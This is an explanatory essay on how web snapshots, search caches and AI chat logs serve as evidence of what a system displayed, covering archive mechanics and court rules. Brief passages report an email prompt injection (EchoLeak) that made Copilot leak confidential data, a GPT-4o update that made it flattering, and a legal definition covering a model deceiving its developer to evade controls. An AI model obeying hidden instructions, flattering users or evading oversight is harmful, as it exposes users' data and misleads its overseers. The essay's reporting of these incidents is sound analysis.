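# Proving what a system showed: web page snapshots and logs of AI model outputs

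## What it takes to show what a system displayed

Web page snapshots and logs of AI outputs record what a computer system displayed at an earlier time. A snapshot is a dated copy of a web page as it reached a program that visits and saves pages. A log is the system operator's stored record of the inputs, the outputs and the conditions around them. Customers, courts, journalists and safety researchers look for these records when a page has changed or a conversation has ended and someone needs to know what was displayed. This practice is old for web pages but newer and much less settled for the outputs of AI models. *Up to Date or Out of Luck* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2004) had already pointed out that stored copies of web pages could show customers terms that a business no longer offered.

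Two complaints about the bank Santander UK, which went to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service and ended in early 2026, show the difference a record makes. In the first, a customer, Mr M, had bought an electric bike with a 500-watt motor in 2024. After it was stolen, he went back to the same web address in April 2025 and ordered what he thought was the same model, but while assembling it he found that it had a 250-watt motor. The retailer would not refund him, so he claimed against Santander, whose credit card he had used. British law makes a card company liable, in some circumstances, for a seller's misrepresentation. In *DRN-5910759*, the ombudsman compared "webpage histories" for the two years. The pages looked very similar, but the 2025 page listed a 250-watt motor, and Mr M lost. His grievance was that the retailer had not made the change prominent, and the ombudsman could not tell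 from the histories whether the page had carried a notice of it when the new motor was introduced, though it seemed not.

In the other complaint, *DRN-5841033*, Santander had no record of the chat to compare. Mr W needed his full credit card number, did not have the card, and tried the bank's automated chatbot without success. Santander explained that it keeps chats only when the customer has logged in to online banking first. The Financial Ombudsman Service accepted Mr W's account because there was no transcript, but rejected his complaint because a chatbot was unlikely to give out a full card number anyway and he could have found it by logging in. The missing record did not affect the outcome, since the decision did not depend on the chatbot's exact words.

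In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death in November 2022 and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a traveller could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but the airline's policy page ruled that out. An Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal held that the airline was equally responsible for information on a static page and information from a chatbot. The chatbot's answer was harder to prove, however, because if Moffatt had closed the window without saving it, the only record would have been Air Canada's, if one existed.

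### What, when, to whom, which version, and why

Anyone reconstructing a display wants to know what the system showed, when, to whom and why, and which version of the page or model produced it. A record that is good enough to establish one of these can be useless for establishing another.

People can disagree about what a system showed even when they have a picture of it. The Guardian published examples of bad health information from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results. Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal. A cropped image can reproduce the words accurately but leave out the links and warnings around them, or the question that produced them. Records can also leave gaps in time. Mr M's page histories established the wording at two points, but not in the months between them.

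People often forget to ask to whom a web page was shown, because they assume everybody saw the same thing. In *White v. PayPal*, a lawsuit over PayPal's discount-code service, Honey, the company sought arbitration and had to show that each plaintiff had agreed to its terms on signing up, in some cases a decade earlier. *If You Don't Keep Good Records, Don't Be Surprised*, by the law professor Goldman, reports that PayPal apparently had no copy of its own 2015 sign-up page. For 2019 it had an archived copy of the screen for people joining by email, but apparently none of the plaintiffs had joined that way, so even an accurate copy would not show what they saw. In February 2026 the court refused arbitration for ten of the twelve named plaintiffs, partly because of gaps like these and partly because some of the sign-up pages had presented the terms badly.

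A person harmed by an AI output may not have seen it. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that, he alleges, falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. Search Engine Journal reports that he learned of it in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. No court has tested the claims. Probably only Google's own records could establish how many other people received the same summary.

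To ask which version produced a display, and why, one needs to know how the system makes what it shows.

### Copies of pages, logs, and how a model writes

A web server sends a page to anyone who requests its address. Crawling means using a program to request a page, save it, and follow its links to other pages. The saved copy, with its date, is called a snapshot. Search engines crawl the web to build their indexes. A search cache is the copy of a page that a search engine keeps from its latest crawl and may show to users. The next crawl overwrites it. A web archive keeps the older copies as well. The nonprofit Internet Archive runs the best-known one, the Wayback Machine, which holds many dated snapshots of the same address. In both cases someone other than the site's owner makes the copy, so PayPal could turn to the Wayback Machine for pages it had failed to keep.

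The operator's own software writes a log as the system runs. For an AI product, a log entry may include the user's message, the output, the time and the settings in use. Outsiders can see the log only if the operator shares it.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that this one comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until a special token ends the answer. If *c* stands for everything the model received and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

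P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

Choosing each token is called sampling, and it usually involves chance. Suppose a model gives "days" a probability of 0.95 after the words "within 90". Sampling will then choose "days" about 95 times in 100 and another token the rest of the time. A setting called temperature raises or lowers the chances of unlikely tokens, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. The same input can therefore lead to different text.

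The *c* in the formula is the context, which includes the user's question, earlier messages in the conversation, and any documents or search results the product has fetched. It usually also includes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message and that the user often doesn't see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example of how much the system prompt can matter. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI attributed this to a modification of the system prompt.

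A model version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company can sell different versions under the same name. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which kept its name but became markedly more flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which came to suspect that several changes had done harm in combination, though each had looked beneficial alone. A user's screenshot from that week might show the flattery and the name GPT-4o, but not that the underlying model had changed.

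### Incidents, and what different people need from a record

The usual word for an event in which an AI system does harm is "incident", and the most widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set it out. An AI incident is an event or circumstance, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

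- injury or damage to the health of a person or group
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" when such harm could plausibly follow but has not. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes the distinction as one between actual and potential harm.

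Laws define incidents differently, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of their definitions. The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", with a list of harms close to the OECD's but a higher threshold for most of them. California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident", which New York has adopted. This can include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no one has yet been harmed. Sidhu and colleagues also raise the unsettled question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

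All these definitions are awkward for record-keeping because they can be applied only after an output has had its effects. The OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, counts the MacIsaac summary as meeting the criteria because it damaged his reputation and lost him a concert. Mr W's chat, which led only to frustration, would be unlikely to qualify. No one could have reliably classified either output when it was produced. Operators also do not notice every harm themselves. An analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the failures it examined in cloud services for generative AI.

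People investigate an incident to find its causes, usually so that they can prevent it from happening again. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds other uses for the same information, such as discovering new risks, testing whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. The displayed output alone is not enough for this work. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe what happened but omit the information needed to explain why the assistant complied. For that, an investigator would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text, and documentation of the defences before and after the repair. The OECD's reporting form requires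 less. Seven of its 29 items are mandatory, including supporting material, but the date, the name and version of the system, and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. A submitter could therefore complete the form by attaching a screenshot as the supporting material, without identifying the version.

A party to a lawsuit often needs much less evidence. Moffatt had to prove it more likely than not that the chatbot had given a particular answer and that relying on it had cost money. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision doesn't identify the software that produced the answer or explain why it did, but Moffatt still won. The record does have to be genuine and concern the right exchange, and courts test this under their own rules of evidence.

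Auditors want a representative picture of how a system behaves. For *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025), the Lending Standards Board used 190 mystery shoppers to review webchat at ten British banks and lenders, covering both human staff and chatbots. Credit Connect reports in *Financial services providers' webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* that 59% of those who dealt with an AI chatbot found the exchange unhelpful or very unhelpful. That describes the service customers were getting, but it would not have helped the ombudsman find out what Mr W was told by Santander's chatbot. Moffatt's screenshot proves that Air Canada's chatbot gave a bad answer once, but doesn't show how often it did so.

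### Pages and outputs side by side

The table gives the usual position for three kinds of display. A personalised page here means one whose content depends on who is viewing it, such as an account screen behind a login.

| | Who can see it | Who can copy it | Can it be fetched again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static public page | Anyone with the address | Any visitor, search engine or web archive, and the operator | Yes, until the operator changes or removes it; after that, only from a copy |
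| Personalised page | The user and the operator | The user and the operator; public archives generally cannot reach it | Only through the user's account or the operator's systems, and only while the underlying data stay the same |
| Model output | Usually the user and the operator | The user, by saving it, and the operator, by logging it | The saved text can be reopened if it still exists; sending the same input again produces a new output, which may differ |

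Real products do not always fit one row of the table. Goldman notes that the Wayback Machine often renders even public pages incompletely, and that it misses app interfaces and usually moving content. AI Overviews also fit more than one row, because a model writes them but they appear on a search page open to everyone. *Google AI Overviews Flagged for Health Misinformation After Investigation Finds Medical Errors* reports that The Eve Appeal, a British cancer charity, found that repeating the same health search produced different summaries drawn from different sources.

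## How search caches and web archives record a page, and why search caches were withdrawn

To make a snapshot, a crawler takes an address from a queue and sends the site's server an ordinary request for the content at that address. The server returns a status code (200 means success), a few header lines and a body. The headers give the body's type, its length and sometimes the date it last changed. The body is usually HTML, which is the text of the page plus instructions for laying it out. The crawler saves the response with the time, searches the HTML for more addresses and adds them to the queue. Some of these addresses lead to other pages, and others to the images, style sheets and scripts that a browser needs to draw this page, each of which the crawler has to request separately.

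*Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) explains that most crawlers work breadth-first, fetching everything linked from a site's front page before going a level deeper. This gives a more consistent picture of the site as a whole, but a page's images may be held in the queue, so the crawler can fetch them at a very different time from the page itself.

A search engine and a web archive record a page in much the same way, but only the archive still has the old copy after the next crawl. *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (2012) reports that, in one of its samples of web addresses, the Internet Archive held 55,293 copies of 783 addresses, or about 71 each, while Google held one copy each of 523 addresses. Google and Bing seemed to keep a cached copy for a month at most.

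Most search caches had wide coverage, however. In February 2006 McCown and Nelson, in *Characterization of Search Engine Caches*, sent 5,200 one-word queries to each of four search engines and picked one of the first hundred results of each query at random. Google and Yahoo had cached about 80% of the results and MSN, Bing's forerunner, 93%, but Ask had cached fewer than 9%. The Internet Archive had copies of only 46% of the same addresses, and it then took 6 to 12 months to make a new copy public. Where the dates allowed a comparison, 84% of the cached copies were up to date. When Google's copy was out of date, the median lag was seven days, though in one case it was 343. A search cache was therefore often the best way to recover a page's text from the previous week, but it was almost no use for recovering text from the previous year. McCown and Nelson warned that the caches "do not represent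 an institutional commitment to preservation".

### How an archive stores and dates a page

Archives commonly store what their crawlers receive in WARC (Web ARChive) files, each of which is a long series of records. Fetching one address typically produces a record of the crawler's request and a record of the server's response, with the headers and body as they arrived. Each record begins with a few lines that give its type, the address, the time of capture, the length and usually a digest, which is a short string computed from the content. In practice, different content gives a different digest. If the crawler later fetches the same address and gets the same digest, it can avoid storing the content again by writing a brief "revisit" record that points to the earlier copy.

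A photograph on the page has a separate record with its own capture time, which may be in another file. No single stored object therefore matches what a visitor saw, and the archive has to assemble the page each time someone requests it. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) compares this to a library book whose photographs are added only after the reader opens it.

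Many archives use Memento, a protocol for requesting past states of a web address. Its specification, RFC 7089, calls the live page the original resource and a copy of one of its earlier states a memento. A TimeMap is a list of the mementos of one address. Software can send an archive an address and a target date, and the archive returns the memento it selects as the best match, commonly the nearest in time. The reply's Memento-Datetime header gives the time of capture. It is easy to confuse with Last-Modified, a header that the original site's server may send to give the time of the page's latest change. If a page last changed in March and a crawler captured it in June, Last-Modified gives the March date and Memento-Datetime gives the June date.

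Site owners have several ways to opt out. They can list the parts of a site that named crawlers should leave alone in a robots.txt file, which sits at a fixed address on the site, but crawlers can ignore it. They could also add a "noarchive" tag to a page's HTML to ask search engines to index the page without offering a cached copy. McCown and Nelson found the tag on only 2% of the HTML pages in their sample. They also found that search engines ignored the Cache-Control header and were as likely to cache pages marked "private" or "no-store" as any others. According to The Intercept (2023), the Internet Archive originally followed robots.txt but announced in 2017 that it would stop and would take exclusion requests by email.

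### A page captured on Monday and on Friday

Suppose an archive captures an online shop's returns page at 9:00 on Monday and again at 9:00 on Friday. The page allows 30 days for returns in the first capture and 14 days in the second. A customer who ordered on Wednesday wants to know which rule the page showed that day.

If the copies are genuine, they prove that the shop's server sent the crawler the 30-day text on Monday and the 14-day text on Friday, so someone changed the page at least once in the 96 hours between. They don't show which text the page had on Wednesday. They also don't prove that the page went straight from 30 days to 14, since it might have allowed 21 days on Tuesday. The customer would be worse off with a search cache, because Friday's crawl would have overwritten Monday's copy and left nothing to suggest that the page had ever allowed 30 days.

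The Last-Modified header can narrow this down. If Friday's response has a Last-Modified time of Tuesday at 18:00 and the header is accurate, the 14-day text was in place from then until Friday's capture, so the customer knows what the page said on Wednesday. However, servers typically omit the header when they generate a page on demand. McCown and Nelson found a valid one on only 46% of the live pages they checked, and they note that some servers return wrong values. The header also comes from the shop's own server, which is a problem if the shop is the other party to the dispute.

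If both copies allow 30 days, the page may still have changed between them. The shop could have cut the period to 14 days on Tuesday and restored it on Thursday. A crawler is more likely to miss a temporary change if it visits less often. If it visits every 96 hours and the shop shows a different text for six hours, at a time unrelated to the visits, the chance that a visit falls within those six hours is 6/96, or about 6%. Hourly visits would be certain to catch the change.

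Some websites avoid this problem by keeping a complete history of changes. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, stores every revision of every page. But *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) found that an old revision could appear with the current versions of its images and style sheets, so the page as a whole might never have looked like that, even though its text was right for the date.

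### How a snapshot can mislead

Web archives have the same problem on a larger scale. Ainsworth and colleagues examined the Internet Archive's copy of a weather forecast page dated 9 December 2004. Its satellite image showed clear weather, while the icons near it showed cloud and a chance of rain. The archive had captured the icons about ten hours after the page, but the satellite image nine months after it. The page had 128 embedded parts, 34 of which were missing from the archive. The rest dated from between 1.8 months before the page and 8.1 years after it, a spread of 8.3 years, but appeared together under one date.

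A late capture is not necessarily a wrong one, because a logo may stay the same for ten years. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore compare three times: *T*₀, when the crawler captured the page; *T*, when it captured the embedded part; and *L*, the part's Last-Modified time. Where the crawler captured the part after the page, there are two clear cases:

- if *L* ≤ *T*₀ < *T*, the part already existed in that form when the crawler captured the page, so the two belong together
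- if *T*₀ < *L* ≤ *T*, the part changed after the crawler captured the page, so the combination is false

If a part captured later has no Last-Modified time, they class it as "probably violative", because the server probably generated it on demand. A part may not match the page even if the two were captured seconds apart, because it can change in between.

The errors that Weigle and colleagues found in archived copies of CNN's front page are much harder to notice than a satellite image that contradicts the forecast beside it. From 24 April 2015, CNN's server sent browsers a partly empty page with scripts that fetched many of the stories separately. The Internet Archive's standard crawler, Heritrix, doesn't run scripts, so it did not collect the story files along with the page. When someone later opened a copy, the Wayback Machine filled the gaps with the story files it had from the nearest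 dates. In a sample of 600 copies from September 2015 to July 2016, 45 displayed the same lead headline, "Fear is not strength", which came from the Democratic convention in July 2016. A reader who opened one of the September copies would have seen news from ten months later. In almost 15,000 copies, the stories below the lead were more than two days away from the date on the page, and in the worst case 90 days away.

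The remedy is to crawl with a real browser, which runs the scripts and saves whatever they fetch. This is much slower, so the Internet Archive still did most of its crawling with Heritrix when Weigle and colleagues wrote. Its "Save Page Now" feature, which lets anyone request a copy of a single page, uses a browser. For a page with many scripts, a requested copy is therefore likely to be a better record than one from a routine crawl.

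Scripts can also cause problems when someone views the copy. The viewer's browser runs the archived page's original scripts, and if one requests material from a live address, today's content can appear inside a page with an old date. *Adapting the Hypercube Model to Archive Deferred Representations and Their Descendants* (2016) calls such material a "zombie resource". Sometimes the request fails and part of the page is missing. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022), a study of archived pages with missing parts, says that such anomalies can create security vulnerabilities. Whoever controls the live address can choose what the old page displays without changing the archive's files. An investigator who suspects this can compare the displayed page with the stored response.

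An accurate copy of a personalised page may not show what a particular person saw, which was also PayPal's problem with its 2019 sign-up screen. A crawler, like any other visitor, has a location and a window size. CNN usually sent visitors from outside the United States to its international edition, and which story files its page loaded depended on the width of the browser window. A reader in London and a crawler in California could each have an accurate record of "the CNN front page" at the same minute, with different stories on it.

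In all these cases the archive's operator is acting in good faith, but in early 2026 Wikipedia's editors found that the operator of archive.today was not. The site, which has no connection with the Internet Archive, captures single pages on request, and English Wikipedia cited it almost 690,000 times. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that in January archive.today began an attack on a small blog, using a script on its CAPTCHA page, where visitors prove that they are human, to flood the blog with traffic. Wikipedia's editors were already debating whether to drop the site when, on 18 February, evidence emerged that its operator had edited some of the stored pages, replacing one of the operator's own aliases with the name of the blog's owner. Two days later the editors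 decided to stop using archive.today and remove the links. Tom's Hardware also reports the alterations and says the altered pages were copies of a post on another blog, which the attacked blog's owner had cited when writing about the attack.

Some editors thought the decision went too far. One commented that the alterations came from a single, unusual quarrel and did not show that the operator tampered with copies generally. That is true, and most of the 690,000 links probably led to faithful copies, but a reader could not tell from a copy alone whether it was faithful. The reader needed a second copy, held by someone else, to compare it with. When a sceptic asked for proof of the alterations, another editor pointed to archived copies of the altered pages. But many of the links led to pages that nobody else had saved, which was also the main argument against removing them.

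### Google and Bing retire their caches

For two decades, search engines had automatically supplied such second copies of recent pages. Google withdrew its copies in stages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Drops Cache Link From Search Results* (2024) reports that the link to the cached copy had disappeared from search results by 25 January 2024, after a couple of months of tests. People could still reach the copy by typing "cache:" before an address. A few days later Danny Sullivan, Google's search spokesman, confirmed that the company had retired the link. He called it one of Google's oldest features and said it "was meant for helping people access pages" when pages often failed to load. Google no longer saw a need for it because loading had greatly improved. The company would also remove the "cache:" command in the near future.

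Sullivan also said he personally hoped Google might link to the Internet Archive from the same place, but he made no promises. Search Engine Land's *Google Search officially retires cache link* said the cache had become a standard tool for many searchers and for people who work on websites' search rankings. Google had not designed it for these users, and Sullivan did not mention their uses in his explanation.

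Google Search began linking to the Internet Archive on 11 September 2024. According to Internet Archive's *New Feature Alert* (2024), users reach the links by clicking the three dots beside a search result, choosing "More About This Page" in the panel that opens, and following the link to the Wayback Machine. Google told 9to5Google (2024) that many people, including researchers, valued being able to see earlier versions of a page, but it left the job of keeping those versions to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit.

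The "cache:" command stopped working about nine months after Sullivan's notice, Search Engine Roundtable reports. Old web addresses of cached copies now redirect to a page of search results, according to PPC Land, so citations that used those addresses no longer lead to the copies. Google also deleted its instructions for the command. Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes Cache* used the Wayback Machine to look for the date of the deletion and found a copy of the instructions from 17 September 2024. The deletion therefore happened on or after that date, but the copy doesn't show how much later.

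Sullivan had said that Google would keep respecting the "noarchive" tag. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Drops Support For Noarchive Meta Tag Directive* (2024) reports that Google had stopped by October 2024, since there was no longer a cached copy for the tag to hide.

Bing also withdrew its cache links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Tests Removing Cache Link From Search Results* (2024) reported a trial in April, and Microsoft announced on 11 December that it had removed them. Search Engine Land's *Bing officially removes cache link from search results* says that the "cache:" command was removed too. Microsoft explained that the web had become more reliable and that "many pages aren't optimized for cache viewing", in a statement that Neowin's *Microsoft follows Google's footsteps, removes cache links from Bing search results* prints in full. This fits Weigle and colleagues' finding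 at CNN that saved pages became less likely to display properly as sites came to rely on scripts.

Both companies still crawl the web and let site owners see what the crawler received from their own pages, but outsiders have lost access. If the customer in the Monday and Friday example had a dispute with the shop today, only the shop could look up what Google's crawler had last received from its returns page.

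The Wayback Machine does not fully replace search caches. It has far more copies of each page it covers, but in the 2006 sample it covered barely half as many pages as the larger caches did. The Internet Archive has since grown to more than a trillion pages, so the gap may no longer be the same size. But an archive may not have recently visited an obscure page that changed last week, whereas a search engine nearly always had.

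Both companies produced cached copies as a by-product of indexing and displayed them to help people whose results would not load. Courts, journalists and customers found another use for the copies, but the companies withdrew them once the original reason was gone, without setting out to destroy evidence. Evidence that a company produces as a by-product lasts only as long as the company needs it for its original purpose. The same is true of a chat history that a company keeps so that users can resume old conversations, or an old model version that it keeps running because customers still pay for it.

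### Publishers block the Internet Archive

Unlike search engines, the Internet Archive exists to preserve pages, but it depends on site owners to let it copy them, and many news publishers have begun to refuse. In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news websites and found that 241 disallowed at least one of four crawlers associated with the Archive. USA Today Co., the largest newspaper company in the United States, owned most of the 241. By May the count was 382, including 342 local outlets (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*). About 93% of the sites were American, but the list also included European media (heise online, *Fighting AI training*).

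Some of the 141 additional sites may already have had their blocks in place, because between January and May Deck and Tameez added crawler names to their search and looked at sites outside the original list. The AI-detection company Originality AI gives another figure, 23 major news sites. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s* (Lozo, 2026) presents the 23 as part of the 241, but they come from a separate check for a crawler called "ia_archiverbot". Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that it doesn't use a crawler of that name. Blocking only "ia_archiverbot" therefore shows what a publisher wants but doesn't keep the Wayback Machine out. Even an entry that names the right crawler is better evidence of what a publisher wants than of a gap in the collection, because the Archive announced in 2017 that it would no longer follow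 robots.txt.

Some publishers have gone further than robots.txt. According to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, the New York Times confirmed that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers, which the digital-rights group EFF describes as using technical measures beyond robots.txt. Looking up the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. paper, in the Wayback Machine brings up a message that the address "has been excluded". The Financial Times blocks every bot that tries to read its paywalled articles, including the Archive's, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. Reddit announced its own block in 2025.

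The publishers are mainly worried about AI companies. They want payment when AI companies train models on their articles, and several are suing over it. They also fear that a company they have blocked could collect the same articles from the Archive. Robert Hahn of the Guardian was most concerned about the Archive's API, which lets programs request data in bulk. He told Nieman Lab that, for AI companies, the API "would have been an obvious place to plug their own machines into". A spokesperson for the Times said that AI companies were breaching copyright by using Times content on the Archive to compete with the paper.

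There is little direct evidence of this. The Guardian had not documented any such scraping of its pages, and in May Deck and Tameez wrote that no news publisher had confirmed a case to them. But the fear has some basis. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found Internet Archive data in major AI training datasets.

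Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the publishers' concerns were "understandable, but unfounded". The Wayback Machine is for human readers, Graham wrote, and the Archive limits the rate of requests, filters and monitors traffic, and responds to new patterns of scraping. Graham has also called the Archive "collateral damage" in a conflict between publishers and AI companies. "Unfounded" seems too strong, because rate limits make bulk copying slower and more expensive but cannot guarantee that a determined company gets nothing. They also don't affect what companies copied earlier. Graham's point about the harm of blocking is stronger, because news sites edit articles after publication, sometimes without a notice, and an archived copy is often the only public record of the original wording.

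Web archives would miss many pages even if no site blocked them. The Pew Research Center found, in a study the Internet Archive cites, that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible ten years later. Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Archive, found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the pages that had vanished from Pew's sample. Blocks add to these losses by keeping the Archive from pages it would otherwise have visited often.

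Whether an archive can later produce a blocked page depends on whether the block stops it from collecting the page or only from showing it. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that the Guardian keeps its articles out of the API and filters them from the Wayback Machine's public interface, but does not stop the crawler. The Archive may therefore still be collecting copies that it could produce later, if the Guardian agreed or the dispute ended. A block like the Times's is meant to keep the crawler from receiving the page at all. If it works and the Times then rewrites an article, the Archive will have no earlier copy to release, even if the two sides later reach an agreement.

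## When a court accepts an archived page or a chat log as evidence

A party to a lawsuit can use an archived page as evidence only if the judge admits it. Admission lets the judge or jury deciding the facts consider the copy, but the other side can still argue that it is wrong or proves little. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern admission in US federal courts. None of them deals specifically with archived pages or chatbot conversations, so judges apply the rules they use for letters, photographs and bank statements.

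### The federal tests

Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Monday's copy of the online shop's returns page is relevant to what the page showed on Wednesday, but doesn't prove what it showed. PayPal had a weaker argument for the relevance of its copy of a 2019 sign-up screen that apparently none of the plaintiffs had used.

The party offering an item, called its proponent, also has to authenticate it. Rule 901 requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the proponent says it is. The jury decides whether it is genuine, so a judge who suspects that a screenshot is fake may still have to admit it. Most other conditions of admission have a stricter standard, under which the proponent must persuade the judge that the condition is more likely than not met. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes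 to the evidence rules, and his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) says that the committee wants to write this stricter standard into the text of Rule 104.

Rule 901's examples of sufficient proof include testimony from a witness with knowledge and, in Rule 901(b)(9), evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) conflates whether a record is genuine with whether its contents are reliable. A chatbot log can easily be genuine and still have unreliable contents, because a logging system can accurately record a wrong answer. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that an October 2025 memo to the committee warned that abolishing the provision could have unintended consequences for simple machine-made records.

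Rules 902(13) and 902(14) allow a written certificate to replace a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that the record came from an electronic process or system that produces accurate results. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that this combines Rule 901(b)(9) with an older procedure for certifying business records. The proponent must also give the other side notice. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. The certificate typically says that the copy and the original have the same digest. This shows that the copy matches the file on the phone or disk, but not that the file is genuine, since a forged file and its copy would also have the same digest.

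Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. An archived page can raise two hearsay questions, one about the words on the page and one about the archive's record that the page carried those words on a certain date. *Old websites seldom die*, Peplinski's guide for Michigan lawyers, cites several rulings that the archive's record is not a statement because a machine generated it. At least one court has treated the record as a business record, which is an exception to the hearsay rule. A company generally can't raise a hearsay objection to the words on its own website when an opponent offers them against it. Contract terms usually fall outside the rule as well, since the party offering them wants to prove what the parties agreed,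 not that an assertion in them is true.

A court can take judicial notice of a fact, which means accepting it without proof. Rule 201 allows this when the fact is not open to reasonable dispute, either because people in the area generally know it or because the court can readily check it in "sources whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". In a civil case, the jury must then treat the fact as conclusive. Authentication has a much weaker effect because it leaves the jury free to disbelieve the item, and this difference helps explain why judges disagree about taking judicial notice of archived pages.

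### Who can vouch for an archived page

In *Specht v. Google* (2014), a software developer accused Google of infringing his trademark "Android Data" and offered archived screenshots to help show that he had kept using the name. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude them. The judge had reasonably wanted authentication from someone with personal knowledge of the archive's reliability, and the developer had not supplied it.

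The prosecutors in *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a criminal case about a network of hijacked computers, called the Internet Archive's office manager, who explained how the Archive collects and keeps pages, compared the screenshots with the Archive's own records and testified that they matched. The Second Circuit, in New York, upheld the admission of the screenshots. Hashem and Grinberg (2022), in *5th Circuit Raises Bar for Introducing Historical Snapshots of Websites Into Evidence*, count the Third Circuit on the same side. *Gasperini* is consistent with *Specht*, where the proponent had no witness who knew the archive.

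How much such a witness has to know was the issue in *Marten Transport v. PlattForm Advertising* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. Marten wanted to prove that PlattForm's websites had displayed Marten's information on particular dates, and it relied on Christopher Butler of the Internet Archive. PlattForm raised five objections:

- nobody could tell which of three crawlers had collected a given page
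- images sometimes appeared as black boxes
- the crawlers could not capture some pages, or captured them only in part
- Butler had a "very, very high level of trust" in the crawlers but would not guarantee their accuracy
- Butler had never prepared a crawl and did not know the algorithms behind it

The court rejected all of PlattForm's objections. PlattForm had not explained why it mattered which crawler had fetched the page. A witness could say what the Archive's records contained without being an engineer, and Rule 901 does not require a guarantee. Missing images didn't matter because Marten was trying to prove that certain material had been on the sites, and the archive's failure to collect part of a page was no reason to doubt what it did collect. PlattForm had also offered no evidence that the Wayback Machine added anything except its toolbar and the code that makes links work.

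That last point was fair on the evidence before the court, but PlattForm could make a better argument today by pointing to the later headlines that Weigle and colleagues found on archived CNN front pages. This problem can matter a great deal in a case about whether some text was on a site on a particular day. A simple page that carries its text in its own HTML doesn't have it, so an opponent would have to show that the page in question was built in a way that allows it.

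### What the Internet Archive's affidavit says

Few cases justify calling an archive employee as a witness, so the Internet Archive offers a standard affidavit. In it, an employee describes the Wayback Machine, explains how each copy's web address encodes the date and time of capture, and states that the attached pages are true copies of the Archive's records. The employee also warns that the date applies to the HTML file and that images on the page may have been captured at other times, so a lawyer using the 2004 weather page would need to check when its satellite image was captured.

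The Archive employee who signs the affidavit does not know what the page said between two captures, whether the site's server sent other visitors a different version, or whether the person in the lawsuit ever opened the page. The employee also does not vouch for the truth of what the page says. Some courts ask for more technical testimony as well. Peplinski quotes one that wanted a witness who could say that the crawler makes "an unaltered copy of a website as it appears on a given day".

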